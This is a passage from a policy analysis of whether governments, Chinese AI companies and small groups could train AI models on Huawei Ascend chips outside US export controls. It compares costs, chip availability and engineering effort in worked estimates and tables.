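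Tang also describes how quickly a supplier can cut off a customer. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, before any court had ruled. That case concerned diversion, but a buyer of Ascends could lose its Nvidia supply in the same way.

Egypt has received the most concrete offer. In August 2026 Huawei bid to supply its government, within 12 months, with 1,408 top-end 950-series chips for training and another 600 Ascend chips for running models. According to Stan, nobody had confirmed an Ascend export before then, and the US State Department responded by trying to put together a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. At September's price, all 2,008 chips would cost at most $75 million. Pre-training K3 on the 1,408 training chips would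 take almost five years.

The plan covers military and surveillance uses, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s sanctions are now China’s Huawei sales pitch*. A government with such plans may well want chips that no US company can locate or switch off. The newspaper argues that restrictions meant to slow Chinese companies can help them find customers abroad. That is plausible for small state projects, where independence matters more than speed, but not for frontier training, because Huawei can't export enough chips for it.

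Foreign governments and companies may be able to rent time on Ascend chips instead of importing them, since the Ascend cluster in Shantou already serves users outside China. Renting would avoid customs and the wait for delivery, but the Bureau would probably still count it as using the chips, and the user would have to trust a Chinese operator with its data.

### Sanctioned states and small groups

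Russia and Iran can't lawfully buy advanced US chips, so threatening to cut off sales would not influence them. A location check would affect them only by exposing smuggled chips. Russian companies such as Sberbank and Yandex train their own language models, and Russia could afford $56 million to $85 million for a run, but it would struggle to obtain Huawei's chips. Huawei has had trouble completing even small exports to countries on good terms with Washington, and it has more than enough customers in China.

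A small group with a million dollars can bear the penalty on a small training run. Under the assumptions behind the $56 million figure, a 950DT costs about $23 a day, including power, networking and housing. A million dollars buys 43,500 chip-days, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is enough to train a dense model with seven billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The run would occupy 500 chips for three months, and that is few enough chips to rent. The same run would cost about $270,000 on GB300s, so the penalty is roughly $730,000.

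Porting to Ascend may cost a small group more than the hardware penalty. Ten engineers working for half a year cost $1.5 million, twice the hardware penalty in this example, and the group may not have ten engineers. It can avoid most of this expense by choosing a model design that DeepSeek or another developer has already adapted to Ascend.

For many purposes, Russia or a small group can avoid the pre-training penalty by starting from a model someone else has trained. Moonshot and Meituan have released the parameters of K3 and LongCat, so anyone can download a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Fine-tuning it takes far less computing than pre-training, and the Ascend's disadvantage is smallest when running a model.

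### Money and chips at the frontier

An actor that can afford to train a frontier model on Nvidia chips cannot necessarily afford to train it on Ascend. If the run costs C on Nvidia chips and r times as much on Ascend, the actor needs a budget of r × C. An actor with a budget of only C would have to train a smaller model.

Most leading developers do have room in their budgets, because final runs are a small part of their spending. OpenAI's took up 9.6% of its research computing in 2024. If a developer with the same split moved only the final run to Ascend at a ratio of 3.7, its research computing bill would rise by

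(3.7 − 1) × 9.6% ≈ 26%

Moving only the final training runs would raise Zhipu's bill by 33%, since those runs took up 12.3% of it, and MiniMax's by 61%, since they took up 22.6%. A rich company could pay any of these increases. Moving the whole programme at the same cost ratio would multiply the bill by 3.7, or by a little under three if half of the other work were inference. Only a company with large profits elsewhere or state backing could keep paying that. On money alone, the assumption that companies could absorb the penalty holds for the US leaders and the Chinese internet companies, but is doubtful for the start-ups.

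It fails because too few chips are available. The next table shows how long different stocks of chips would take to complete a training programme, assuming the programme uses five times the compute of the final run. The Meituan row uses LongCat's measured throughput, and the other rows assume each chip delivers 21% of its BF16 peak.

| Stock of chips | K3-scale final run | K3-scale programme | Grok 4-scale final run |
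|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt's training cloud, as offered (1,408) | 4.8 years | 24 years | 99 years |
| DeepSeek's reported allocation (16,000) | 5 months | 2.1 years | 8.7 years |
| Malaysia's whole budget (23,000 of the 910C) | 2.5 months | 1 year | 4.3 years |
| Meituan's cluster (50,000) | 2.7 months | 1.1 years | 4.7 years |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster (160,000) | 2 weeks | 2.5 months | 10.5 months |
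| Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 950DTs (320,000) | 8 days | 5.5 weeks | 5.2 months |

The last two rows are optimistic because they exclude the extra failures in very large clusters. If every failure halted the whole cluster, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would take about 1.7 times as long.

Several Chinese actors could therefore train a model like K3 on chips outside the mandates within a few months, and could do so again each year. The only candidates for a run the size of Grok 4's, which is already more than a year old, are the Chinese state and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek would need to receive its full chip order and stop serving users. Anthropic could easily pay the extra cost but couldn't buy the chips, because no seller has them.

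The final table judges each actor on all four conditions. "K3-scale" means pre-training a model of that size within about six months.

| Actor | Money | Chips | Engineers | Freedom from punishment | Could it absorb the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state and telecom operators | ample | first claim on national output | yes, with Huawei | high | K3-scale easily; Grok 4-scale by starving other users |
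| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | ample | large orders, long waits | yes | fairly high, less to lose since November | K3-scale |
| Meituan | enough | over 50,000 in use | proven on LongCat | fairly high | K3-scale |
| DeepSeek | depends on new funding | 16,000, with 160,000 planned | among the best on Ascend | fairly high | K3-scale, at the expense of its users |
| Moonshot | enough to rent | needs a landlord | strong, mostly on Nvidia | fairly high | K3-scale if it finds the chips |
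| Zhipu | tight | uncertain | some Ascend experience | high, already blacklisted | one final run, hardly a whole programme |
| Gulf states | ample | a few thousand at most | few on Ascend | low | no |
| Malaysia and Egypt | limited | about 2,000 for Egypt, undecided for Malaysia | would rely on Huawei | low to moderate | small models and inference |
| US and allied laboratories | ample | none | strong, on other chips | very low | no |
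| Russia and Iran | enough for one run in Russia | no confirmed supply | some in Russia | high | only if Huawei exports to them |
| Small groups | a few million dollars | hundreds, rented | few | depends on the country | small models and fine-tuning |
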